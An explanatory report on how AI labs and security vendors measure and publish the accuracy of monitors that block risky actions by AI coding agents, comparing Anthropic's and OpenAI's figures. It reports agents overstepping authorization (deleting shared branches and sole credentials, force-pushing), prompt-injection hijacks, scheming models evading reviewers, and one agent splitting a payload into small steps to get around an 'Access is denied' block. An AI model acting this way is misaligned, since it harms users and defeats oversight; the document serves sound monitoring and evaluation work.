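# How vendors and labs report the accuracy of AI agent safety monitors

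## What agent safety monitors do and how their accuracy is measured

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the model's instructions. For example, an agent can delete a file, where a chatbot would only explain how to do it. A tool call is an instruction to take one action, such as running a command, sending a message or fetching a web page. A coding agent works through a task by making a series of tool calls, reading the result of each before making the next.

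Some calls do damage. An agent can ask the user before making each risky one, but people stop reading the prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineering account of its coding agent, reports that users accept 93% of prompts. Many deployments therefore leave the decision to a monitor, an automated system that inspects what an agent reads or does and blocks, flags or allows it. Vendors often call it a guardrail. To interpret the accuracy figures that laboratories and vendors publish for their monitors, a buyer needs to know where the monitor sits, what it is supposed to stop, and which calls were used to calculate the figures.

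In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work within a code project. Some branches exist only on the user's machine, and others are on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern that matched the old ones and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the local copies.

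### Where a monitor can sit

A monitor can scan web pages, files and command output before the agent reads them, looking for text that tries to redirect the agent. Anthropic runs a probe of this kind. When the probe flags content, the system still passes it on but adds a warning telling the agent to keep to the user's request. The probe would have had nothing to find in the branch case, because the trouble began with an innocent instruction from the user.

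A monitor can also inspect each action before it runs, which is the last chance to prevent damage. Anthropic uses a classifier for this. OpenAI uses a separate agent that approves or denies a coding agent's requests to act outside its sandbox, the isolated workspace where the coding agent can run commands freely (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). According to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a check at this point can catch attacks that look harmless as input and become malicious only in the resulting action.

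Finally, a monitor can read the whole record of a session, often called a trajectory. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows why this helps with an example in which an agent finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public sharing link. Each step looks routine, but together they leak a confidential document. OpenAI has run a monitor over tens of millions of its internal coding trajectories, and SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade news site, reported that the monitor checked them after the agent had acted. A check that late can flag the deleted branches but can't prevent the deletion.

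The positions can overlap. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a trajectory monitor that can pause a session while it is still running. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of checks that the company was using together by October 2026, from probes on the model's internal activity to human responders. An accuracy figure for one layer does not describe the others, and a problem counted as "detected" may have been detected too late.

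### Four causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and any of them could explain the branch deletion. The agent may be overeager, meaning that it understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake and think a shared branch is its own. A prompt injection may have hijacked it, meaning that an attacker planted instructions in a file or web page to divert it from the user's task to the attacker's. Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own, using the cleanup as cover. Anthropic wrote that it did not then see this kind of misalignment in practice.

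*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes four coding agents that were casually asked to tidy a folder of five files, two of them trash. Three of the four also deleted the only copy of a set of production credentials. The researchers class this overeagerness as a failure of authorization, separate from incompetence or attack. When they removed an explicit statement of what the agent was allowed to touch, and changed nothing else, the share of overeager runs in Anthropic's Claude Code rose from 0.0% to 17.1%.

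The delete command can look the same in all four cases, but a monitor needs different evidence to catch each one. To catch overeagerness, it has to compare the action with what the user authorized. To catch an honest mistake, it has to know who owns the branch. The best evidence of an injection is the planted text. A misaligned model may choose steps that look fine individually, so that the misalignment shows only in its reasoning or over a long stretch of its behaviour.

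A monitor's inputs therefore determine much of what it can catch. Anthropic withholds tool results and the agent's own prose from its action classifier so that neither hostile text nor a persuasive excuse can sway the verdict. This makes the classifier more resistant to injections but worse at catching some honest mistakes. For example, when an agent names a job the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent got the name from a real query or made it up.

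Test results vary by cause. OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic injection cases in three categories of attack. Trębacz and colleagues report that the injection figure drops to 90.2% across all categories, mostly because the reviewer approved cases it did not rate as serious enough to deny. They also warn against relying on the reviewer to stop a scheming model, which could write a harmless-looking request or stay inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions.

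Lin and colleagues found much wider gaps when they ran the same monitors on several public test sets. One monitor, TRACES, caught 96.3% of unsafe runs where the risk built up over many steps, but only 16.2% on a set of direct and indirect attacks. Part of that drop may be due to unfamiliar data, since the researchers trained every trainable monitor on the first set. But another monitor, PolicyGuard, did worse on the first set, catching 22.2% of the slow-building risks and 85.1% on a set of leaks, credential abuse and similar hazards. A buyer can't tell which risks a monitor catches from a single recall figure that doesn't specify what made the runs unsafe.

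### Counting the outcomes

Take an invented example. An agent makes 1,000 tool calls, careful reviewers label 20 of them dangerous, and the monitor blocks 65.

| | Monitor blocks | Monitor allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous calls | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless calls | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

All the basic measures are ratios of numbers in this table.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
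|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | harmless calls blocked ÷ all harmless calls | 49 ÷ 980 = 5% |
| Miss rate (false negative rate) | dangerous calls allowed ÷ all dangerous calls | 4 ÷ 20 = 20% |
| Recall (true positive rate) | dangerous calls blocked ÷ all dangerous calls | 16 ÷ 20 = 80% |
| Precision | dangerous calls blocked ÷ all calls blocked | 16 ÷ 65 = 25% |
| Accuracy | correct decisions ÷ all calls | 947 ÷ 1,000 = 94.7% |

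Recall is one minus the miss rate, so a report needs only one of them. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) writes the two error rates as conditional probabilities: the chance of an alarm given a harmless action, and the chance of no alarm given a dangerous one. Each is calculated within one row of the table, so neither changes merely because the test set holds more dangerous calls. Precision is calculated down a column, so it depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are dangerous. On 500 dangerous and 500 harmless calls, the same monitor blocks 400 of the dangerous ones and 25 of the harmless ones, for a precision of 94%. Its precision is higher here only because the base rate has gone from 2% to 50%.

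Plain accuracy is misleading because it can rank a monitor that never flags a call above one that works. The monitor that never flags a call gets all 980 harmless calls right and scores 98.0%, while the working monitor scores 94.7%. If only one call in 1,000 were dangerous, the monitor that never flags a call would score 99.9% without stopping the dangerous one.

Recall alone does not account for false positives, so a monitor that blocks everything has perfect recall. In *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of rogue agent behaviour, a pattern-matching monitor caught 86% of the rogue cases but also flagged 78% of the harmless ones. A language model acting as judge had somewhat higher recall, at 95.4%, and a much lower false positive rate, at 5.6%.

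Someone has to label the calls before a monitor's error rates can be measured. A log of live traffic supplies only the bottom row of the first table, 65 calls blocked and 935 allowed. The resulting 6.5% block rate is neither a false positive rate nor a miss rate. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a monitor built for production use, also distinguishes block rates from error rates, which require examples with known labels.

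A monitor's error rate also depends on whether one item is a call, a session or a whole task, because errors on individual calls accumulate over a task. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates that if a monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless calls and a harmless task contains ten of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, provided that the errors are independent.

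### Thresholds, the ROC curve and its area

Many monitors produce a score, and whoever runs the monitor picks a threshold above which it blocks. The invented monitor might behave like this at three settings:

| Threshold | Dangerous calls blocked (of 20) | Miss rate | Harmless calls blocked (of 980) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 | 60% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 20% | 49 | 5% |
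| 0.2 | 19 | 5% | 294 | 30% |

Each row is an operating point, which is a threshold together with the false positive rate and miss rate it produces. A vendor that quotes the miss rate from the bottom row and the false positive rate from the top row is combining results from two thresholds, and the monitor can't achieve both at once. The rates can also change while the threshold stays the same, and *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tracks how they change when a developer updates the underlying model.

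Monitors that don't produce a numerical score have the same tradeoff between false positives and misses. Anthropic instructs the first stage of its classifier to "err on the side of blocking." A second stage then reconsiders whatever the first one flags, which cuts the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but raises the miss rate on real overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%.

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots a monitor's recall against its false positive rate at every possible threshold. A good monitor's curve climbs steeply at the left edge, where false positives are few. Ray applies a classical result to show that no rule, ensemble or wrapper can beat the best curve attainable from the information it uses, and that extra information can never make that best curve worse. Real classifiers fall short of this ideal, and extra information can make them worse. Anthropic's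 classifier, for example, performed worse on overeager actions when it also read the agent's messages and tool results. Ray's result also covers only single decisions whose outcome does not affect what comes next, whereas a blocked agent usually tries something else.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC or AUROC) summarizes the curve in one number that doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect ranking.

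An agent makes so many harmless calls that a tolerable false positive rate may be 1% or well below, but the part of the ROC curve below 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to the AUC. A monitor could catch nothing at false positive rates below 1%, catch everything at higher rates, and still have an AUC of 0.99.

Gao found something similar with monitors that read a model's internal activations. On AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection, one monitor had an AUC of 0.922. At the threshold meant to hold false alarms to 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and considers the test too small to settle much. The threshold was also stricter than it sounds, because the 5% limit applied to each case of ten attempts, which is roughly 0.5% per attempt if all ten are safe and independent. But an operator who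 can tolerate few false alarms would have to use a strict threshold. On two other test sets, the higher AUC came with the lower detection rate at the 5% setting. An AUC of 0.957 went with 64.2% detection, and an AUC of 0.935 with 71.9%.

### Attack success rate

Reports on prompt injection often give an attack success rate instead, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal against the whole system. Roughly, it is a product:

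attack success rate = share of attacks the agent acts on × monitor's miss rate on those actions × share of missed actions that achieve the goal

If an agent acts on 2 attacks in 100, the monitor misses half of the resulting actions, and every missed action succeeds, the attack success rate is 1%. With the same monitor, the rate for an agent that acts on 40 attacks in 100 is 20%. The rate also depends on how often missed actions succeed. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which tests monitors for agents that act in the physical world, reports how often unsafe instructions get past the monitor separately from how often harm follows. The rate of harm is typically lower because the agent sometimes fails to carry out the instruction.

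Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) shows that a system's attack success rate can be much lower than its monitor's miss rate. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each. With the monitor on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. With it off, the average success rate was still only 0.09%, because the models resisted nearly every attack themselves, so the monitor had almost nothing to catch. On a separate set of synthetic attacks built to find the monitor's weak points, the monitor missed 7%.

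In the same evaluation, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% under Auto-review. This is a worse result for the system as a whole but much stronger evidence that the safeguards helped, since they cut successful attacks by more than two-thirds. The reviewer's share of that reduction is unclear, because full access also removes the sandbox.

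## Reading the figures that AI laboratories publish

In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for the classifier behind auto mode, a Claude Code setting in which the classifier handles most of the approvals a user would otherwise give. OpenAI followed in April with figures for Auto-review, which does a similar job in its coding agent, Codex. Both companies measured false alarms on real work by their own staff, and both relied heavily on invented cases to measure misses. Their percentages are mostly not comparable because the two companies assembled their test cases so differently.

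### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

The first stage of the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and answers yes or no without reasoning. The second stage runs only on the minority of actions that the first stage flags. It reads the same material but is instructed to reason carefully, and its verdict overrides the first. The two prompts differ only in their final instruction, so the system can reuse most of the first stage's computation.

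The classifier therefore blocks an action only when both stages flag it. The second stage can release a harmless action that the first stage flagged, but it can't catch a dangerous one that the first stage let through. Adding the second stage can only lower the false positive rate and raise the miss rate, or leave them unchanged. Anthropic measured both changes on three test sets, with the classifier running on its Sonnet 4.6 model.

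| Test set | Size | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | False positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Subtraction gives the second stage's own results. Of 1,000 harmless calls, the first stage flags 85 and the second releases 81 of those, or 95%. Of the 1,000 synthetic data leaks, the first stage flags 982 and the second wrongly releases 39, or 4%. Of the real overeager actions that the first stage flags, the second wrongly releases about 11%. The second stage is good at telling harmless calls from dangerous ones, but it is almost three times as likely to wrongly release a flagged overeager action as a flagged data leak.

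Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For example, a user says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the recorded history of the code. The user asked for a cleanup but never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as standing permission. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. A data leak is probably easier to judge because a session seldom contains anything that looks like permission to send passwords to a stranger's server.

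The second stage is more worthwhile when dangerous actions are rare. If one reviewed call in 1,000 is overeager, the second stage spares about 780 harmless calls for each additional overeager action it lets through. If one call in 20 is overeager, it spares only about 15. A company might accept either tradeoff if its agents work on disposable test machines, but might refuse the second if they can reach a production database.

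The false positive rate also affects whether long sessions can finish. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually finds another way, so a single false alarm leads to one retry. But after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, auto mode stops the agent and calls in the user, or ends the process if no user is present. An agent doing only harmless work would reach 20 blocks after about 235 reviewed calls on average at a false positive rate of 8.5%, and after about 5,000 at 0.4%. The first stage alone would be safer, but it would keep interrupting the long unattended jobs that auto mode is meant to allow.

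### How Anthropic chose its test cases

The 10,000 calls came from Anthropic's own employees, whose work and habits may not resemble a customer's. Anthropic defines the false positive rate as the share of benign actions blocked, but it doesn't say how it decided which of the 10,000 were benign. If it assumed that they all were, the 0.4% is the share of all calls blocked, and some of the 40 or so blocked calls may have been blocked correctly. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the 10,000 include calls that its allow rules pass without review, which would lower the reported rate.

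The 52 overeager actions are the most informative cases in the evaluation because agents attempted them during real work. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set is missing overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may well be the hardest to catch.

Anthropic also used these cases during development, both to tune the first stage and to help decide what the classifier should read. One version that read only the tool calls missed even fewer dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had clearly asked for, so Anthropic added the user's messages back. A monitor tends to do better on cases it was tuned on than on new ones, so the miss rate on new overeager actions could be above 17%. With only 52 cases, the measured rate could also be noticeably too high or too low by chance.

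The 6.6% for the first stage corresponds to 3.4 actions out of 52, which can't be a count from a single pass. Anthropic may have averaged several runs, but it gives no explanation.

The synthetic leaks outnumber the real cases but cover a much narrower range of actions. They include web requests carrying sensitive data, code pushed to untrusted servers and passwords embedded in web addresses, often disguised. The classifier's default settings have more than 20 block rules, which also cover disabling logs, scanning for usable credentials and skipping the safeguards on shared systems. The 5.7% miss rate on leaks doesn't measure how the classifier handles those other actions. The 52 real cases may include some of them, but Anthropic doesn't break the cases down by type.

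Customers can change the block rules, the exceptions and the list of systems the classifier should trust. A customer who adds a broad exception is running a different monitor from the one in the table, and needs to measure its accuracy again.

The March evaluation has no test set of injected agents and gives no error rates for the probe that scans incoming text. Later outside tests by Trajectory Labs covered injections. Anthropic also runs the classifier when one agent hands work to another and when the result comes back, but gives no separate figures for these checks.

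Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number." It says auto mode is a large improvement for someone who has been running Claude Code with all permission checks switched off, but may leave someone who reads every request carefully worse off. It advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

Auto-review handles Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox, such as reaching a blocked network address, editing a file in another folder or opening a new website. According to the product's documentation, OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates and the relevant tool calls with their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks. Anthropic's classifier receives neither the agent's updates nor the tool outputs.

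Trębacz and colleagues published these results on 30 April 2026, for a reviewer running on GPT-5.4 Thinking at its low reasoning setting:

| Measure | Test cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of requests to leave the sandbox | Requests that OpenAI users had approved, March 2026 | 99.1% |
| Approval across all actions | Internal deployment, including actions inside the sandbox | 99.93% |
| Recall, overeager actions | Synthetic | 90.3% |
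| Recall, prompt injection | Synthetic, three attack categories | 99.3% |
| Recall, prompt injection | Synthetic, all attack categories | 90.2% |
| Recall, MonitoringBench (hard version) | Whole trajectories | 96.1% |

None of these figures comes with a sample size. A recall of 90.3% could mean 28 catches in 31 cases or 903 in 1,000, and a reader cannot tell which.

The two approval rates are nearly the same result with different denominators. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, Codex took 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. The reviewer denied seven, or about 1% of the requests it judged and 0.07% of all actions. The 99.93% approval rate fairly measures how rarely the reviewer interferes with the work, but it counts the 9,280 sandboxed actions as approvals even though the reviewer never judged them.

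In the same snapshot, Codex found a safer route after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, it would have stopped 720 times. Trębacz and colleagues base their claim that Auto-review reduces stops roughly 200-fold on this kind of comparison. It is good evidence that Auto-review is convenient, but it doesn't show whether the 713 approvals were right.

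The 99.1% figure measures how often Auto-review agreed with users when they approved a request. The remaining 0.9% would be a false positive rate if every request the users approved had been harmless. But OpenAI built Auto-review partly because users approve commands they don't fully understand, so some of the 0.9% may be dangerous requests that the reviewer rightly stopped. The reviewer may also have repeated some of the users' mistakes, and each of those is counted as a success in the 99.1%.

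The two injection results differ because the headline figure of 99.3% covers only three kinds of attack: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data to an outside server. The 90.2% figure, which Trębacz and colleagues give in a footnote, also covers categories such as destructive deletions and data tampering. Including these raises the miss rate 14-fold, from 0.7% to 9.8%.

Recall in the omitted categories must be lower than the average, since the strong categories pull the average up. If the omitted categories made up half of the test set, recall on them would be about 81%; if they made up a quarter, about 63%. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the actual figure without the number of cases in each category.

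The headline can reasonably be defended, because the researchers often agreed with the reviewer that the missed cases were not serious enough to deny. If that judgement is right, many of these "misses" are disputes about the labels, and the 90.2% is too harsh. But a buyer may judge seriousness differently. A bank is unlikely to regard tampering with records as minor, so it should start from 90.2% and ask to see the disputed cases.

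The MonitoringBench result uses a looser rule, which counts a trajectory as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it. This is sensible if one rejection is enough to stop the attack, but the reviewer also gets credit for rejecting a harmless step. At a denial rate of 0.9% per request, a harmless session with 50 requests has about a 36% chance of at least one denial, assuming the decisions are independent. Interpreting the 96.1% requires knowing how many harmless trajectories of the same length also contain a rejection, as a share of the total, and Trębacz and colleagues don't report this.

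They report that human and automated red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to defeat the system, found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, but they give no success rate for these attempts. The high recall figures come from a fixed set of cases, so they don't measure how well the reviewer performs against people actively trying to fool it.

OpenAI has since added an evaluation called "Respecting Auto-Review" to its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published in October, lists it under alignment, next to "Obeying Restrictions". Buyers should distinguish an agent's willingness to respect a reviewer from the reviewer's accuracy. A more cooperative agent may send fewer dangerous requests, but the reviewer can still miss the same share of them.

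### Comparing Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures

Anthropic's classifier misses 17% of overeager actions, and OpenAI's reviewer misses 9.7%. These rates don't show that OpenAI's monitor is almost twice as good, mainly because Anthropic tested on real cases and OpenAI on synthetic ones.

Trębacz and colleagues had good reason to use synthetic cases, because ordinary internal traffic contains too few dangerous actions to test on. But whoever writes a synthetic case has to decide where the agent oversteps, which may make the overstep easier to see. Anthropic's classifier failed mostly where the user's permission was ambiguous, and that kind of ambiguity is hard to invent. The classifier's miss rate was three times as high on real cases as on synthetic ones, but this comparison is only suggestive, because the real cases were overeager actions and the synthetic ones were data leaks.

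The false alarm figures have a similar problem. OpenAI's reviewer denied 0.9% of the user-approved requests, and Anthropic's classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless calls. But OpenAI's reviewer handles requests to leave a sandbox, which have already passed through one filter and are likely to be riskier on average than a coding agent's calls in general. Its higher denial rate could come entirely from this harder mix of cases. Each monitor also checks only part of what its agent does, and the two check different parts.

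Both companies report errors per action or per test case, but a blocked agent may try again. After a denial, both products prompt the agent to look for a safer approach instead of pursuing the blocked one, and both intervene after three denials in a row. If an overeager agent made three attempts at the same goal, and the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each, at least one would get through 43% of the time. The real figure should be lower, since a classifier that rejects one version of an action will probably reject close variants for the same reason. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. Neither company reports how often the agent reaches the forbidden result by another route.

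Finding out which monitor is more accurate would require running both on the same labelled calls. The Trajectory Labs injection tests covered both products, but they measured whole systems, not the monitors alone.

### OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents

OpenAI also monitors the coding agents its own staff use, and it reports a different kind of figure for this monitor. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the system as of March. GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end, reading the whole conversation and the agent's private reasoning, and sent suspicious cases to people. Over five months, it reviewed tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. In real use, it raised none at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

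These alert counts don't give an error rate. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the monitor raised a moderate alert in at most one session in 20,000. That could be because misbehaviour is rare or because the monitor misses most of it. The monitor's precision is also unclear, because many of the 1,000 alerts came from OpenAI's own testers deliberately provoking it, and Tarre doesn't report how many of the rest were real problems. The absence of top-level alerts is mildly reassuring at best, since a model that schemed well enough to avoid detection would also trigger none.

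The closest thing to a recall figure is OpenAI's statement that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. It also found cases that employees had not reported. But employees report problems they can see, and those are probably easier for a monitor to catch too. Tarre also does not give the number of reports. Catching all of them would be weak evidence if there were only five, and even with 500 it would be strong evidence only about conspicuous incidents.

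Tarre reports that OpenAI acknowledged it could not yet confidently measure its monitor's miss rate on open-ended real traffic. The monitor had a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI noted that the test was easier for the monitor than real use in several ways.

The monitor was still useful. In one session it flagged an agent that had met an "Access is denied" error and tried to get around it, at one point splitting a suspicious payload into small steps so that no single step looked wrong. The agent eventually gave up and complied. OpenAI investigated and found that its own instructions had encouraged this behaviour. It rewrote them, and similar incidents became less frequent. An operator can learn from true alerts like this one without knowing how many incidents the monitor missed, but a buyer needs that number to judge how much protection the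 monitor gives.

By October 2026 OpenAI was evaluating a larger, layered version of the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, through audits of current internal traffic, and by red-teaming. Each method can produce a miss rate, but the rates would measure different things. Recorded incidents show how well the monitor catches problems that someone has already found, while simulated attacks and red-teaming show how well it catches problems the testers thought of.

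An audit can reveal misses that nobody anticipated if the auditors also read sessions the monitor did not flag. This is slow when problems are rare. If missed incidents were as common as the moderate alerts in March, auditors would have to read at least 20,000 randomly chosen sessions to expect to find one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) accordingly treats monitoring as one method among several, alongside fixed evaluations and adversarial auditing.

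In March, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of internal coding traffic was not covered by the monitor. This figure measures coverage, which Rein and Kaufman (2026) later investigated from inside the company in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*.

### What other developers disclose

Most agent developers had disclosed far less than this by 31 December 2025, the cutoff date for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The index collected public information about 30 widely used agents and found no internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23. So developers could have published an error rate they had measured for a monitor for at most five of these agents. Nine of the 30 had public scores on capability benchmarks.

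Only four agents in the Index had a system card of their own, as opposed to one for the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. This matters to buyers because a model's safety results don't cover the tools, permissions and monitors that a product adds to it. The two companies published the auto mode and Auto-review figures shortly after the Index's cutoff, so it doesn't cover them.

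Enterprise products had the largest gaps. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent. They found nothing for 66% of these entries among enterprise agents, 60% among browser agents and 44% among chat agents. Enterprise vendors tended to present safety as a matter of compliance and data security. HubSpot, for example, has certifications for its Breeze agents and had an outside firm run a penetration test, but it published neither the test's method nor its results. Data-handling certificates are useful, but a buyer can't learn from them how often a monitor lets an agent delete the wrong records.

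Many enterprise platforms also leave the guardrails to the customer, and seven of the 13 in the Index describe options for setting them up. The monitor's error rates then depend on the customer's configuration, so a vendor could publish figures only for a default or sample configuration.

Staufer and colleagues judged the safety reporting of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to be the most consistent and extensive. That judgment covers how much the companies publish, and the Index doesn't compare the accuracy of anyone's monitor. Google's Gemini Enterprise and Microsoft's Copilot Studio are among the eight agents with known incidents or reported security concerns, despite their makers' extensive reporting. Someone choosing either product needs error rates for the specific monitor it uses.

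The Index's researchers read public documents and tried some demos but ran no safety tests, and they may have overlooked some disclosures. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The Index also excludes tools that can only write code and agents that companies use only internally.

### What each laboratory reports and omits

The table sets out the laboratories' results for the three monitors, with OpenAI's approval and recall figures converted into denials and misses.

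| | Anthropic, auto mode classifier | OpenAI, Auto-review | OpenAI, internal monitor (as Tarre describes it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2026 | April 2026 | March 2026 |
| When it checks | Before an action runs | Before an action leaves the sandbox | Within 30 minutes of a session's end |
| False alarms | 0.4% of harmless calls, from 10,000 employee tool calls | 0.9% of user-approved requests denied | About 1,000 moderate alerts in tens of millions of sessions, many from deliberate tests |
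| Misses on real cases | 17% of 52 overeager actions | Not given | None among incidents that employees reported |
| Misses on test cases | 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 9.7% of overeager actions; 0.7% of injections in three categories, 9.8% in all categories; 3.9% of MonitoringBench trajectories | None on a code sabotage test |
| Main omissions | How it labelled the harmless calls; results by type of overeager action; any injection test | All sample sizes; results on real dangerous actions; success rate of red-teaming | Miss rate on real traffic; share of alerts that were correct; number of employee reports |

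## Reading the figures that security vendors publish

A company that buys a monitor from a security vendor may find an error rate only on the vendor's web page, which is sales material. A buyer can learn from the page how the vendor tested the product, but the published error rate doesn't prove that the product works.

Four examples cover most of the range of published figures. Lakera's product documentation page *Agent Behavior Defense* gives a typical rate for the company's customers. In July 2026, NeuralTrust ran its own models on test sets it had assembled itself. *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares DKnownAI Guard, made by the researchers' own company, with three rivals. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* documents one check in the company's open guardrails library, a developer toolkit separate from Auto-review.

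| | Test cases | Who chose and labelled them | Operating point | Tool calls or text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera | Customers' traffic, amount not given | Not stated | After calibration for each customer | Not stated |
| NeuralTrust, jailbreak model | 21,600 prompts, half of them attacks | The seller | Threshold of 0.85 | Text |
| NeuralTrust, injection model | 22,298 passages, half of them injections | The seller, from 12 sources | Threshold of 0.85 | Text, including tool results |
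| Li and colleagues | 1,018 entries from eight public sets of attacks | The seller's reviewers relabelled every entry | One setting per product, chosen by the seller | Text |
| OpenAI | 1,000 synthetic agent traces, half of them dangerous | The developer | False positive rate of 1% | Tool calls and their results |

### Typical rates with no published test

Lakera writes that at production scale, after calibration, customers "typically see a false-positive rate below 0.5%". The page doesn't state how many customers this covers, the sample size or who decided which alarms were false. It also doesn't make clear which detector the rate describes. Much of the page is about a new detector for tool calls, still in beta, but the rate appears at the end of a passage on rolling out enforcement, which follows the same stages as for Lakera's other guardrails.

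The new detector flags a call only if it is dangerous and nothing in the user's or developer's messages justifies it. Lakera recognizes three kinds of danger: leaking data, widening access and destroying resources. A finance department's payment to the wrong supplier doesn't seem to fit any of them, so a detector could score perfectly on Lakera's definition and still miss it.

Lakera says it configured the beta to keep false alarms low rather than catch every marginal case, which is a reasonable choice for a new product. But the page gives no miss rate, so a buyer can learn little from the 0.5% figure.

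### Benchmarks built by the seller

NeuralTrust publishes far more detail. Its jailbreak model, which detects attempts to persuade a model to break its rules, caught 92.0% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless prompts. NeuralTrust built the benchmark around its own attack categories and industry scenarios, and it acknowledges that this favors its own model.

The injection model, which scans web pages, files and tool results for planted instructions, matters more to a buyer who runs agents. NeuralTrust reports 99.8% recall and a 0.6% false positive rate for it. The test passages were all in English and came from the same collection as the training data, although NeuralTrust held them out of training.

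The breakdown by source is less flattering than the headline. About 94% of the injections came from two large groups, mostly poisoned web pages, emails, code and tables, and the model caught essentially all of them. The reported rates imply these misses in three small groups that resemble the work of real agents:

| Source of the injection | Injections | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool results | 127 | 1 | 0.8% |
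| Repository files read by coding agents | 291 | 14 | 4.8% |
| Pages read by browser agents | 53 | 10 | 18.9% |
| All three | 471 | 25 | 5.3% |

The miss rate on these three groups is more than 20 times the headline rate of 0.2%. Someone buying protection for a browser agent should start from 18.9% and ask for a larger test, since 53 pages are very few. In NeuralTrust's favour, the model raised no false alarms on about 3,200 harmless passages of agent traffic, which is more relevant to an agent's work than the overall false-alarm rate of 0.6%.

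### Comparisons with rivals

Li and colleagues took 1,018 entries from public collections that had labelled everything as malicious or harmful. Reviewers judged that 852 deserved blocking and 166 posed no real threat in a business setting. The researchers sent all 1,018 entries to four products.

| | DKnownAI Guard | Lakera Guard | AWS Bedrock Guardrails | Azure Content Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
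| Harmful entries blocked (of 852) | 822 (96.5%) | 812 (95.3%) | 743 (87.2%) | 715 (83.9%) |
| Harmless entries blocked (of 166) | 16 (9.6%) | 21 (12.7%) | 17 (10.2%) | 24 (14.5%) |

DKnownAI Guard came first on both measures, but it led AWS by only one entry on false alarms and Lakera by ten on recall. Reviewers employed by the seller decided which entries were harmful. If they had labeled as harmless ten of the entries that DKnownAI Guard blocked and Lakera allowed, the two products would have tied on recall.

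The seller also chose the settings. Li and colleagues counted any Azure severity score above zero as a block, but counted a Lakera detection only when Lakera reported high confidence. A customer might choose different settings for either product.

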